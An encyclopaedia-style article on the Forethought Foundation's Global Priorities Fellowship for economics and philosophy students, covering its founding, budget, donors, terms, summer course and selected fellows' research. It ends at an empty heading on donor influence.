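# Forethought Foundation scholarships and funding for economics and philosophy students

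## What the Forethought Foundation was and why it funded students

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was a small non-profit project in Oxford that paid graduate students, mostly in economics and philosophy, to study how people can do the most good, especially over the very long run. The philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2018. Its main award was the Global Priorities Fellowship, a stipend of £5,000 a year, and fellows could also ask the foundation to fund their whole degree. The awards have ended. *Forethought Foundation*, an encyclopaedia entry on the discussion site EA Forum, reports that the foundation combined the fellowship with a visiting programme at Oxford University in 2023, that the Global Priorities Institute skipped the combined programme's 2024 round, and that the foundation closed that year.

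The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that MacAskill helped found. Its members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as possible with the time and money they have. The foundation is easy to confuse with Forethought Research, a later organisation that MacAskill also co-founded. Forethought Research studies the transition to advanced AI and has taken over the foundation's old web address.

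### Global priorities research and longtermism

Global priorities research is academic work on how to use limited resources to improve the world as much as possible. *Global Priorities Fellowship*, the Forethought Foundation's advert for its first fellows, placed the subject at the intersection of economics, philosophy, mathematics and the social sciences. Its comparisons are wider than those in most policy research. A health economist may ask which of two malaria programmes saves more lives per pound, while someone working on global priorities asks whether to spend that pound on malaria or on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and what scale could be used to compare them.

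One example from economics is how the tax system should respond to automation, which Eric Donald worked on as a doctoral student at Boston University. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists him in the 2022 cohort. A tax on machines might protect some wages now but slow the growth that would benefit later generations, so the answer depends partly on how much weight their welfare gets.

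One philosophical question in the advert is whether we should maximise expected value even when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one donation would save 1,000 lives for certain, and that another had a one-in-a-billion chance of securing 10<sup>15</sup> lives in the far future. The second has an expected value of 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or a million lives, which is a thousand times that of the first, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Many people are reluctant to accept that the second donation is better. If they are right, some arguments for spending on the far future are much weaker.

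Those arguments belong to longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do now. EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), a notice of grants from a donation platform for effective altruists, gives a strong definition, that long-run effects are "the primary determinant of the value of our actions today". Weaker versions hold only that such effects are one large consideration among others. Longtermists usually argue that if humanity lasts for even a small part of the time that the Earth stays habitable, most of the people who will ever live come after us, and that their interests count as much as ours. Some critics reply that we owe nothing to people who may never exist. Others accept the population argument but doubt that anyone alive today can foresee, let alone steer, what happens in ten thousand years.

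The foundation was most interested in the strong claim, but it did not ask students to believe it. It invited research that defended or criticised the idea, examined what it would imply for present decisions, or mattered for the long-run future without being about longtermism.

### How the foundation began

MacAskill announced the foundation on the EA Forum on 4 December 2018. He had been working on it with Laura Pomarius and was looking for start-up money and promising graduate students. The fellowship was part of the plan from the beginning. The foundation had already advertised it to philosophers on 19 November, and applications closed on 27 December.

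William MacAskill's website lists 2016 as the Forethought Foundation's founding year, but he presented the foundation as a new project in December 2018, so 2018 is the safer date.

The foundation began as a project incubated within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that MacAskill had co-founded in 2012. He hoped to turn it into an independent UK charity in 2019, but it did not become one that year and perhaps never did. The parent charity changed its name to Effective Ventures Foundation in August 2022, and Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) still included Forethought among the charity's own projects. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) did too, although by then the project had replaced its broad remit with research on the transition to superintelligent AI.

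The team started with four people: MacAskill as director, Pomarius as assistant director, Aron Vallinder as research fellow in philosophy, and Philip Trammell as research fellow in economics. They were considering hiring research assistants and operations staff during 2019.

The foundation's stated mission was to complement the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre that Oxford University had opened in 2018 and where MacAskill was also a research fellow. GPI ran programmes that brought researchers to Oxford, while the foundation would support academics elsewhere, in any country. It would begin with economics and philosophy, and its founders hoped to expand later to the rest of the humanities and social sciences. It also offered GPI practical help by improving arrangements for visitors, taking some work off its staff, and advising on strategy. The geographical division was never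 strict, and the 2022 fellows included several Oxford students.

### The case for paying students

The foundation and its donors stated some steps of the argument for funding students and left others unspoken.

The foundation said it believed that the right decisions today could steer the course of civilisation for thousands of years, according to a self-description preserved on ContactOut's company-directory page, *Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research*. If so, research that improves those decisions even slightly is worth a great deal.

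A subject's importance does not by itself justify paying for more research, because many people may already be working on it. The argument also depends on the premise that few academics were working on these questions. This premise is inferred, but fairly secure. The foundation encouraged newcomers and told applicants that they needed no experience in the subject. EA Funds also described the foundation's work as building an academic field, which suggests that few people were already in it.

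The foundation said it aimed to reach beyond Oxford but didn't argue for this at length, so its reason for not simply giving the money to GPI has to be inferred from how academic subjects grow. One institute can employ only so many people. A subject needs supervisors who will take on a thesis, departments that will hire its author and referees who will treat the paper as normal work, and most of those people are at other universities. Colleagues elsewhere might also dismiss a set of ideas as the local interest of one place. But concentrating researchers in one place has advantages too, because they can correct each other's mistakes quickly. The foundation combined the two approaches by backing scholars elsewhere and bringing its fellows to Oxford once a year.

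Student awards in particular depend on the premise that modest support early in a career can draw able people into the subject. The foundation stated parts of this premise. The advert described the purpose as helping promising students contribute to global priorities research, and the foundation justified offering coaching by the "huge influence" that learning to be productive can have on a researcher's output. By 2022 the Global Priorities Institute was giving more social reasons for the fellowship and its own visiting programme. Both were meant to create a community of early-career researchers, put them in touch with one another and help their careers.

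Neither organisation spelled out the causal claim that funding would lead some students to work on these questions when they would otherwise have written about something else. One plausible explanation is that money, senior contacts and a group of peers make it less frightening to choose an unfamiliar topic, which is risky because hiring committees may not know how to judge it. The support also comes while students are still choosing, which matters because doctoral students pick a topic early and often keep working on it for a decade.

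The foundation may often have paid for work that would have happened anyway, since students who applied for a fellowship in global priorities research were presumably already interested in it, and £5,000 is a small sum compared with the cost of a doctorate. This concern applies less to full funding, which can determine whether someone starts a doctorate at all. It also applies less to the community and coaching, which a student could not easily buy with a stipend from somewhere else.

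The EA Meta Fund, a pool of donations for organisations that support other charitable work, gave the foundation $64,000 in March 2019 and published the most detailed reasons of any donor. Its managers saw academia as a good way to spread important reasoning from "very far upstream", before it reaches the people who act on it. They thought academic papers convey arguments more faithfully than talks or blog posts, which tend to leave considerations out. They also thought that papers last, and that their effect multiplies if influential academics cite them. They considered foundational research one of the best ways to improve our thinking about how to do good.

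The managers acknowledged that such research is slow and expensive, that it needs highly trained people, and that leading journals may accept only a few of the resulting papers each year. They judged the possible gain large enough to justify the effort and expense.

This is a case for academic research. It doesn't mention students, though its remark about trained people implies a need for training. The managers did say that much of their reasoning matched that behind another grant in the same round, $80,000 for the psychologist Lucius Caviola to do postdoctoral work at Harvard. There they argued that lack of money should not hold back foundational researchers who have shown excellence. But Caviola had already published 11 peer-reviewed articles, so funding him was much less risky than funding a first-year student who was new to the subject, and the argument for his grant applies only partly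 to such a student.

The published reasons are also deliberately one-sided. The fund's managers, Ding, Foster and colleagues (2019), wrote that they had considered risks and reservations but would not discuss them. They posted the grants on the EA Forum only after the Centre for Effective Altruism had checked and approved them. That charity was housing the foundation at the time, so its approval was hardly independent.

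### The budget and the donors

When MacAskill announced the foundation, it was raising money for 2019 and 2020 together. The outline budget for the two years was as follows.

| Item | Two-year budget |
|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | £300,000 |
| Programmes, including fellowships, small research grants and PhD scholarships | £650,000 to £1 million |
| Office, travel, software, training and similar costs | £170,000 |
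| Total | £1.12 million to £1.47 million |

Programmes therefore made up between 58 and 68 per cent of the planned spending. The foundation did not break this down further, but stipends can only have been a small part of it. The first advert listed five places, which would cost £25,000 a year. Even if all five fellows had renewed and five more had joined in the second year, the two-year total would have been £75,000, less than an eighth of the lower programme figure. Full PhD scholarships were the item that could cost large sums. Major research grants were not in the budget because the foundation expected to recommend them directly to wealthy donors.

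By the time of the announcement the foundation had raised £450,000 and still needed between £670,000 and £1.02 million. Three months later EA Funds estimated the remaining gap at £400,000 to £800,000, depending on how many programmes the foundation ran and how much it gave away. Either other donors had contributed about a quarter of a million pounds or the plans had shrunk a little. The Meta Fund's $64,000, about £49,000 at the exchange rate the foundation was using, covered between 6 and 12 per cent of that gap.

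Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended a grant of £278,488 (about $349,000) and filed it under its work on global catastrophic risks. It described the purpose as promoting academic research on global priorities, especially across the long-run future, and did not mention fellowships or scholarships. The Meta Fund's grant was equally general. Neither donor earmarked money for students, but some may well have reached them, since student awards were among the foundation's main activities.

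The accounts of Effective Ventures, the foundation's parent charity, record £258,080 of grants by Forethought in the year to June 2021, out of total spending of £625,011. The following year, grants rose to £851,806 and total spending to about £3.9 million. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the later figures include spending by the charity's American affiliate. Much of the increase in total spending had little to do with research grants. Marketing alone cost £1.66 million that year, when one of the project's main objectives was to publish and promote MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*.

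The trustees listed grants, networking and mentorship for the fellows "and other researchers" among that year's objectives, so not all of the £851,806 was for students. They did not publish how much of it was for students.

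## The annual stipend, full funding for a degree, and the paid summer course

Besides the Global Priorities Fellowship and the full funding open to its holders, the Forethought Foundation sponsored a two-week summer course in economic theory in 2022 and 2023. The course offered students travel and accommodation but no stipend, and they did not need to be fellows.

### The first fellowship terms

For the first round, the Forethought Foundation invited applications from full-time master's and PhD students in any year of study and any country. Students who had applied to start a degree in autumn 2019 could also enter, even if they did not yet have a place. The foundation strongly encouraged members of groups underrepresented in academia to apply.

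The foundation planned to reply to applicants by the end of January 2019. Payments would begin in September 2019, so a student already halfway through a degree would wait about seven months for the money after hearing back.

Fellows applied for one year at first. They could then keep extending the fellowship until they finished their degree, through what the Forethought Foundation described as a simple process. The foundation listed fourteen fellows from 2019 who were returning for 2020.

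Fourteen is a surprising number, because the advert had offered only five places. The foundation may have expanded the scheme once it saw the applications, or five may have been the number of philosophers it wanted, since the advert appeared on PhilJobs, a job board for philosophers. Either way, the stipends cost more than the advert implied. If all fourteen fellows drew the full amount in both years, they received £140,000 in total, about a fifth of the lowest sum the foundation had planned to spend on programmes in 2019 and 2020. Any new fellows in the second year would have added to that.

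The foundation encouraged fellows to spend the stipend on research expenses, such as conference fees or computer equipment, but the advert did not require this. The foundation also promised sessions with a productivity coach and a yearly workshop, where fellows could discuss their topics with senior researchers and exchange ideas with each other. It promised to pay all the costs of the workshop, and encouraged fellows to keep in touch online for the rest of the year.

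### The terms in 2022

Later rounds also opened in winter. A newsletter for effective altruists, *EA Updates for January 2021* (2021), gave 10 January as the closing date for that year's round. The Global Priorities Institute's page for applicants shows that the terms had changed by the following winter.

| | First round | 2022 round |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | £5,000 a year | £5,000 a year |
| Duration | One year, extendable to the end of the degree | One year, renewable for a second |
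| Students | Full-time master's and PhD students, including those about to start | Master's and PhD students, including those about to start |
| Postdocs | Not invited | Eligible, but without the stipend |
| Full funding | Open to fellows, by separate application | Not among the listed benefits |

The two-year limit did not affect most master's students, whose courses last one or two years, but it reduced the maximum for doctoral students. Someone starting a four-year PhD could receive up to £20,000 under the first terms but only £10,000 under the 2022 terms. For a six-year American doctorate, the maximum fell from £30,000 to £10,000.

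The foundation gave no public reason for the limit. The limit allowed the same money to reach more people, which suits a scheme meant to introduce students to a subject. But it also made the award less useful to students choosing a thesis topic at the start of a long degree, who perhaps most needed assurance that support would last. The rules tightened again in the programme that replaced the fellowship, where the Global Priorities Institute told former fellows they would not usually receive another stipend.

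In 2022, postdocs could join the Forethought Foundation's fellowship for the coaching, events and company of other fellows, but they received no funding. At least one postdoc joined that year, Ross Pain, a philosopher of biology at the Australian National University.

Applicants in 2022 sent a CV of up to four pages, the names of two referees and a short statement explaining why they wanted to take part and describing their interest in, and experience of, global priorities research or effective altruism. The referees only had to complete a short form, not write letters. Those who wanted only the fellowship also sent a writing sample that best represented the quality of their research. They did not need a research proposal, but applicants who used the same form to apply for the Global Priorities Institute's visiting programme did.

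The research still had to relate to global priorities. The organisers said this most likely meant economics or philosophy, but they might consider candidates from other fields. As in the first round, applicants for the fellowship did not need experience of the subject, though those without any would have had less to write about in their statement.

### Why the stipend was only a supplement

Spread over a year, £5,000 is about £417 a month, which would not cover rent and food in most university cities, let alone tuition. The foundation did not present the stipend as enough to live on. It advertised the fellowship as part-time and remote, so fellows stayed at their own universities and continued their degrees. The advice to spend the money on conferences and computers also makes sense only if someone else is already paying the student's rent.

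Some fellows had other funding for their studies. The philosopher Dylan Balfour, a 2022 fellow, was doing his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh. On his CV, he describes the fellowship as "£5000 and attendance at a Global Priorities Institute workshop". He also lists a scholarship from Edinburgh that paid his full fees and a stipend from 2019 to 2022. Hayden Wilkinson, a 2019 fellow, was studying at Princeton on a Fulbright scholarship, an American government award for international exchange.

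A student with no other income could not have started a doctorate on £5,000, but a supplement can still change what a student does. Balfour was also working as a tutor, and the money might let someone in that position teach less and do more research, or pay for a trip to meet the few other people working on the same problem. Because his Edinburgh scholarship ended in the year he became a fellow, the new money may also have helped him through the last part of his thesis.

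### Full funding for a degree

Full funding was supposed to solve that problem. The foundation told prospective fellows that they would have "a good chance" of getting it, but they had to apply for it separately after winning the fellowship. Successful applicants starting a PhD in 2019 would receive the money from the beginning of their studies.

The advert offered full funding only for a PhD, while MacAskill's announcement of the foundation two weeks later offered it for a PhD or a master's. Neither defined "full". Full funding would normally cover tuition fees and living costs, but these vary so much between countries and universities that the term does not imply a particular sum.

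The offer would have mattered most to students whose universities had admitted them without funding, since they might otherwise have had to turn down their places. Admission without funding is common in Britain, whereas leading American departments usually pay their doctoral students' fees and a living allowance.

Requiring students to win the fellowship first let the foundation look closely at a small group before committing a large sum to any of them. This was less convenient for students who needed the money to start in autumn 2019, because they had to get through two competitions between December and the beginning of term while also waiting to hear from universities. The "good chance" also depended partly on donors, since the foundation was still raising its budget.

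There is no public record of how much full funding the foundation paid, who received it or when the offer ended. The foundation's pages about its fellows describe their degrees and research but don't identify anyone whose degree it paid for, and its parent charity's accounts give only totals for all grants. Full funding is not among the benefits listed for the 2022 fellowship. The foundation may have ended it by then or continued to offer it privately to fellows.

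### The summer course

Far more is known about the summer course because its teacher, Philip Trammell, published the numbers and the complaints. Trammell was an economics student at Oxford, one of the foundation's first research fellows, and a Global Priorities Fellow. He proposed the course in November 2021. In *2-week summer course in "economic theory and global prioritization"*, Trammell (2021) planned to teach 10 to 25 people, mostly students near the end of an undergraduate economics degree or the start of a graduate one. He wanted to cover topics that were useful for global priorities research but often left out of ordinary economics courses.

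One was growth theory, the study of why economies expand over long periods. Another was the strategy of giving, including whether a donor should invest money for decades before spending it, and whether a donation adds to what a cause receives or leads other donors to give less. He took mission hedging from finance, the practice of buying investments that pay most when the problem the donor cares about gets worse. He also planned to teach quadratic funding, a way of paying for public goods in which many small contributions attract more matching money than a single large one.

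Trammell also hoped to save students from some dead ends. He had in mind a group of papers that use a mathematical trick to calculate how much a society should pay to avoid losing a given proportion of its consumption. The trick does not work for calculating how much to pay to avoid human extinction, although it looks as if it should. He knew of about half a dozen economics students, including himself, who had tried to extend the papers and given up. Failed attempts like these are seldom published, so a student working alone at another university could easily lose months on the same idea.

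The course, *Topics in Economic Theory and Global Prioritization*, ran from 20 August to 2 September 2022. It opened with a weekend of background in philosophy and mathematics, followed by a week of macroeconomic theory and a week of microeconomic theory. Students had two 90-minute lectures on each of twelve days, for a total of 36 hours. On most mornings Trammell also spent an hour going through the previous day's exercises. Students stayed at Worcester College and could remain for a third week, with no timetable, to discuss research and meet people in Oxford.

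Trammell accepted 46 of the 179 applicants, or 26 per cent. Trammell's *ETGP 2022* reports that 34 of them went to at least part of the course. Several others could not attend because the course clashed with the start of term or with the mathematics classes that some universities hold before a PhD.

Sixteen of the 34 people on the course were doing an economics doctorate or about to begin one, and three were at master's level. Six worked as research assistants or in similar pre-doctoral jobs, and another six were economics undergraduates or recent graduates. The remaining three were an assistant professor of economics and two people who had never studied for an economics degree. The course therefore reached some people whom the fellowship excluded.

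Women made up 25 per cent of applicants, 20 per cent of those accepted and 15 per cent of those who attended, or five people. Trammell noticed how few women had applied while reading the applications and tried not to reject women unfairly. He accepted 20 per cent of the women (9 of 45) and about 28 per cent of the other applicants. With numbers this small, the gap could easily be chance.

### What the students thought of it

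Twenty-four people, 71 per cent of those who attended, answered the feedback survey. All were satisfied to some degree, and one called the course "one of the best courses of my life". Two said they would not recommend it to people with similar skills and interests. One of them, who could stay only for the first week, later explained that the course seemed to be mostly an overview of results, with too little about current research methods to help a doctoral student in environmental economics.

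Some students found the lectures and even the conversation hard to follow without a strong background in economics, mathematics, philosophy and effective altruism. Trammell accepted part of the blame because he had advertised the course equally to older undergraduates and new graduate students, then written most of it at graduate level once he saw who would be coming. He called this "a bit of an unfair bait and switch". Other respondents disliked how few women and non-white people attended.

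Eighteen of the 24 respondents wrote that the course may have changed some of their research plans or directions, the outcome that mattered most for the foundation's purposes. Six of these wrote that it did or almost certainly did. The most common changes were more interest in growth theory, in economic theory rather than work with data, in doing an economics PhD, and in explicitly longtermist research.

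These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much the course achieved. Ten attendees did not answer. If none of them changed their plans, the share reporting a possible change falls from 75 to 53 per cent, and the share reporting a definite or almost certain one from 25 to 18 per cent. Trammell published the results within about three weeks of the last lecture, so respondents were reporting their intentions while still excited by a good fortnight, and the survey could not show whether anyone went on to write a different thesis.

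The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the course from students' existing interest in the subject. Asking the same question of some of the 133 applicants whom Trammell turned down would have helped. "May have changed" is also a weak standard, since a student could meet it by reading one more paper on growth theory.

Trammell thought the feedback supported running more structured courses, in place of the reading groups and summer research fellowships that effective altruists usually organise. The survey is weak evidence for this, because it did not compare the formats. Respondents most liked meeting people who shared their interests, which they could also have done at a reading group. The exercises, the most course-like part of the course, were their least favourite. But errors had made some exercises impossible to solve and others took too long, so most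 students soon stopped trying, and better exercises might have been more popular. At least one person got lasting use from the teaching, and later wrote about going back to the course notes during a graduate microeconomics class.

For 2023 Trammell planned to correct and simplify the exercises, cut 5 to 10 per cent of the slides from each lecture, and make clear that the course was at graduate level. He also decided to drop quadratic funding and add a second lecture on AI and economic growth. To widen the range of applicants, he intended to ask a mentoring organisation and effective altruism groups outside North America, Europe and Australia to encourage their members to apply. The foundation again offered travel and accommodation, and the course began eight days earlier in August to avoid some of the clashes with term. Trammell put the 2023 feedback in a separate document because he finished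 it so late that he expected little general interest.

The course did not run in 2024, but the Forethought Foundation wrote in *Topics in Economic Theory & Global Prioritization* that it hoped to hold it again in later years. Trammell moved to Stanford University, where in August 2025 he led a two-week course for 48 students on how advanced AI might affect economic growth, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

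## The fields and questions favoured, and the students chosen

Research had to meet only one of the Forethought Foundation's three tests of relevance. One test covered criticisms and defences of longtermism, such as a paper arguing that nobody can foresee the distant results of our actions. Another covered work on longtermism's implications, such as a study of how much a government should spend now on preventing pandemics for the sake of later generations. The third, for work that matters to the long-term future without being about longtermism, was much looser. Research on why some countries develop stable institutions could pass it, and much ordinary social science could be made to fit.

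The foundation also listed example questions for each discipline, and told applicants that its interests were in no way limited to them.

### Questions for philosophers

The question about tiny probabilities of enormous value in the Forethought Foundation's first advert is hard because both answers have problems. People who always maximise expected value must sometimes choose an option that will almost certainly fail, while those who refuse such gambles must explain which probabilities to ignore, and simple rules go wrong. Suppose we ignore any risk below one in a million. Someone could then take a one-in-two-million risk of death every day for 50 years without counting it, although the total risk would be nearly one in a hundred. The foundation wanted to know how the answer affects efforts to improve the very long run, because one person's chance of preventing a global catastrophe is usually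 tiny.

Another question was how bad human extinction would be. A disaster that killed all eight billion people would cause only 80 million more deaths than one that killed 99 per cent of them, but it would also prevent every later generation from existing. If the welfare of those generations counts, extinction may be many times worse than the smaller disaster. Some philosophers hold instead that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, so the absence of later generations would not in itself be a loss.

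The foundation asked how the welfare lost through human extinction compares with the loss of goods such as science and art, and with any value human survival has in itself. These considerations can conflict. If future lives would contain more suffering than happiness, extinction would prevent a harm in terms of welfare, but it would still end science and art.

### Questions for economists

The economics questions come from Forethought's *Affecting the very long run*, a list of possible projects at the foundation's former web address, which now belongs to Forethought Research. The list is undated, so the first applicants may have read a different version.

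One project was to adapt growth models to the long-term risks and benefits of growth. In the usual models, an economy may slow down but never ends. The simplest change is to give every year a small probability, *h*, that a catastrophe ends civilisation. Civilisation then lasts 1/*h* years on average, or 1,000 years if *h* is 0.1 per cent. Halving the risk adds another 1,000 years, which could easily be more valuable than a decade of faster growth.

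But growth may itself change *h*. New technology can bring new weapons, while richer societies can afford more safety. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which society invests either in technology that raises consumption or in technology that reduces the risk of death. Under reasonable assumptions, and if society chooses well, the risk first rises and then falls, because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. Trammell, a 2019 fellow, found a similar pattern in a different growth model. If these models are right, slowing growth could keep the world in its most dangerous period for longer.

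The list also included the question of when we should leave irreversible decisions to later generations. Waiting allows people to decide with better information, and economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". But later generations may want different things than we do.

Suppose that an irreversible project, such as settling other planets, will be worth either +100 or −100, and that we are 60 per cent sure it is good. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Our descendants will know which it is, but there is only an 80 per cent chance that they will choose as we would want. Leaving the decision to them has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 40, so waiting is better. If that chance were below 60 per cent, deciding now would be better.

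One open question on the list was whether the same reasoning supports preventing extinction even if we cannot tell whether the future will be good, since survivors could still find out and act on what they learn. Another was whether anyone could design institutions that would make descendants carry out our plans using their better knowledge.

### The fellows and their fields

The Forethought Foundation named 14 fellows from 2019 who were returning in 2020, and its 2022 list has 37 names. They divide by field of study as follows.

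| | 2019 fellows returning in 2020 | 2022 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Economics or a closely related subject | 10 | 19 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 15 |
| Politics, psychology or law | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 37 |

Seven of the 2022 fellows are hard to classify, five of them counted here as economists and two as philosophers. Among the economists, Kadeem Noray was on the economics track of a public policy PhD, Simon Lang was in environmental economics, Tom Harris was taking a master's in data, economics and development policy, and Kiran Chawla was combining a law degree with a PhD on welfare models. Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt's profile gives his interests as macroeconomics and political economy but names no department. Of the philosophers, Charlotte Zemmel was in history and philosophy of science, and Urte Laukaityte worked mainly on the philosophy of psychiatry. Without these seven, economists still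 outnumber philosophers, but only by 14 to 13.

Counting two of the 2019 students as economists is also debatable. Brian Jabarian had moved from philosophy to economics, and Danny Bressler was doing a PhD in sustainable development with training in economics.

Economists made up 71 per cent of the earlier list and 51 per cent of the 2022 list. The drop doesn't show that the foundation's preferences changed, because the earlier list leaves out anyone who did not return. Lists of the people who joined in 2020 and 2021 do not seem to be publicly available. At least one other fellow, Fırat Akova, is on neither list; PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes him as a fellow.

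The foundation invited students from anywhere in the world, but everyone on the two lists was at a university in North America, Europe or Australia. Sixteen of the 2022 fellows were at American universities, including four at MIT, and 14 were in Britain.

### A broad test or a bet on the person

The profiles of eight of the 14 returning fellows mentioned the long-term future, later generations, or catastrophic or existential risk. In 2022 only ten of the 37 fellows' profiles did. Counting borderline cases, such as Tess Johnson's work on pandemic ethics and Harry Lloyd's on the ethics of time discounting, would raise the 2022 figure but leave it below half. Fellows who stayed for a second year were probably the most committed to the subject, which may explain part of the difference. Short profiles can also omit a side project that an applicant described to the selectors.

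Some awards are still surprising. Gah-Kai Leung, a politics student at the University of Warwick, studied the ethics of managing earthquake and tsunami risk. Zemmel studied the ethical and political consequences of the methods researchers choose for clinical trials. Lisa Ho, a 2019 fellow, was an MIT economist who worked on development and labour, with an interest in health care and education in low-income countries.

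Leung's subject fits the loose test most easily. An earthquake is unlikely to change the course of civilisation, but governments preparing for one face some of the same problems as they would with a global disaster: the event is rare, the damage is huge, and the people who pay for precautions may never benefit. Ho was also interested in how technology develops, which affects growth over many generations. Zemmel's work needs a longer chain of reasoning, perhaps that better standards of evidence improve many later decisions, but almost any good research on scientific method would qualify on those grounds.

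The other explanation is that the selectors were looking for able students who might move towards the subject later. This fits with their welcoming newcomers and, in 2022, asking applicants for a sample of their best writing rather than a research proposal. It's also possible that Ho qualified simply because global priorities research includes comparing ways to help people alive today. The foundation never published its reasons for choosing anyone, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Both could well be, since a loose test of relevance would have let selectors back someone they thought exceptional.

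### Hayden Wilkinson on tiny probabilities

Wilkinson, a philosopher on the 2019 list, directly addressed the advert's question about tiny probabilities in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), which *Ethics* published in January 2022. The paper begins with a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would use the money to prevent one death from malaria for certain. The other does speculative physics research with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future.

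Wilkinson defends a view he calls Fanaticism. It holds that for any modest value you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better. Philosophers who accept this view usually do so because expected value theory implies it, but Wilkinson argues for it from weaker assumptions.

His simplest argument starts from the idea that it seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger benefit. If each such trade cuts the probability by 1 per cent of its current level, about 2,060 trades turn a certainty into a chance of less than one in a billion. To avoid Fanaticism, a person must refuse one of these trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

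His other arguments concern consistency. Someone who rejects Fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or let absurdly small differences in probability change the ranking. They may also have to base a decision about donating on remote events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. And sometimes they must reject a ranking of two options that they already know they would accept if they learned more about the past.

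Wilkinson admits that his conclusion is counterintuitive but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. He cites a finding that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. But the appeal of each small trade also rests on intuitions about probability, which weakens his reply. The debate has continued in the same journal with Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).

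In the article, Wilkinson thanks the foundation for "generous funding", along with an Australian research training programme. He does not name the fellowship there, but his CV lists it for 2019. He also thanks the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which he was visiting in early 2020 when the article first took shape.

### Basil Halperin on interest rates

Halperin was an economics student at MIT and a 2022 fellow. With Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, he asked what we can infer from financial markets about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

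Their argument is about saving. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief reduces the supply of savings and pushes up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the standard model the real rate is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is impatience, *h* is the yearly risk of death, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1 and expected growth rises from 2 to 30 per cent a year, the interest rate rises by 28 percentage points. Chow and colleagues use growth above 30 per cent as their benchmark for transformative AI that goes well.

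They tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They warned that this was only a correlation and that the data points were not independent. They found similar results using professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

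In an earlier version on the EA Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution objected, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), that economic growth is not really one thing, so the link from AI to higher rates is less simple. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, by then at the University of Virginia, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

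The acknowledgements in the 2023 paper list money from a fund at MIT and from the Institute for Humane Studies, but do not credit the fellowship. They also include thanks to Trammell and the participants in his 2022 summer course, which the Forethought Foundation sponsored, so the foundation supported at least some of the conversations behind the paper.

### Whether the awards changed what students studied

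Neither paper is good evidence that the stipend drew its author into a new subject. Wilkinson had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016 and for GPI in 2018. Halperin said in a podcast interview, Benzell and Fradkin's *Basil Halperin*, that he had read Ray Kurzweil's book on the coming "singularity" at school, and that the language model GPT-3 made him start thinking seriously about AI in 2020, two years before his award. His CV (Halperin 2023) gives his dissertation title as "Essays in Monetary Economics", so the fellowship did not turn his thesis towards AI either. He had also held a fellowship from MIT since 2018 and received four other grants or fellowships in 2021.

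Other fellows had similar histories. In 2021, the year before his award, Balfour published an article on tiny probabilities of huge rewards. Akova wrote his doctoral thesis on effective altruism. Among the 2019 fellows, Max Negele had interned at the movement's organisations, Petra Kosonen sat on the committee of its Oxford group, and Signe Savén was on the board of its Swedish one. Trammell was already working for the foundation.

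If the funding changed anyone's direction, the change should be easiest to see among fellows who started far from the subject. Caleb Maresca's profile described research on using AI to manage investments. He later wrote *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which cites work by both Halperin and Trammell. The foundation hoped for this kind of move, but many economists became interested in transformative AI in those years without a fellowship.

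The case for the awards is stronger if their main benefit was contact with other researchers. *When is philosophy worth funding?*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that academics with broadly similar aims may achieve more if they share ideas and write together. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reported that several papers by outside researchers came fairly directly from their contact with the institute, for example as visitors. Wilkinson, like Halperin, thanks Trammell for discussion, but Wilkinson had worked at GPI and could have met Trammell there without a stipend.

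Halperin now helps to run a fellowship for young economists who study AI, funded by the technology company Stripe. He told Benzell and Fradkin that it partly gives people money but is largely about building a community. About six months after it began, he could not yet name a paper that existed only because of it. The Forethought Foundation had several years to look for such papers, but no evaluation of its fellowship seems to be public, and Trammell's survey covered only his summer course.

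There is even less evidence about the coaching, because nobody published how many fellows used it or whether they wrote more afterwards. There is a little evidence that the recognition mattered, since Wilkinson, Balfour and Halperin all list the award on their CVs, Halperin under GPI's name. For a student with an unusual topic, a competitive award with an Oxford connection may have helped more by reassuring hiring committees than the £5,000 did with living costs.

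### Whether donors shaped the research

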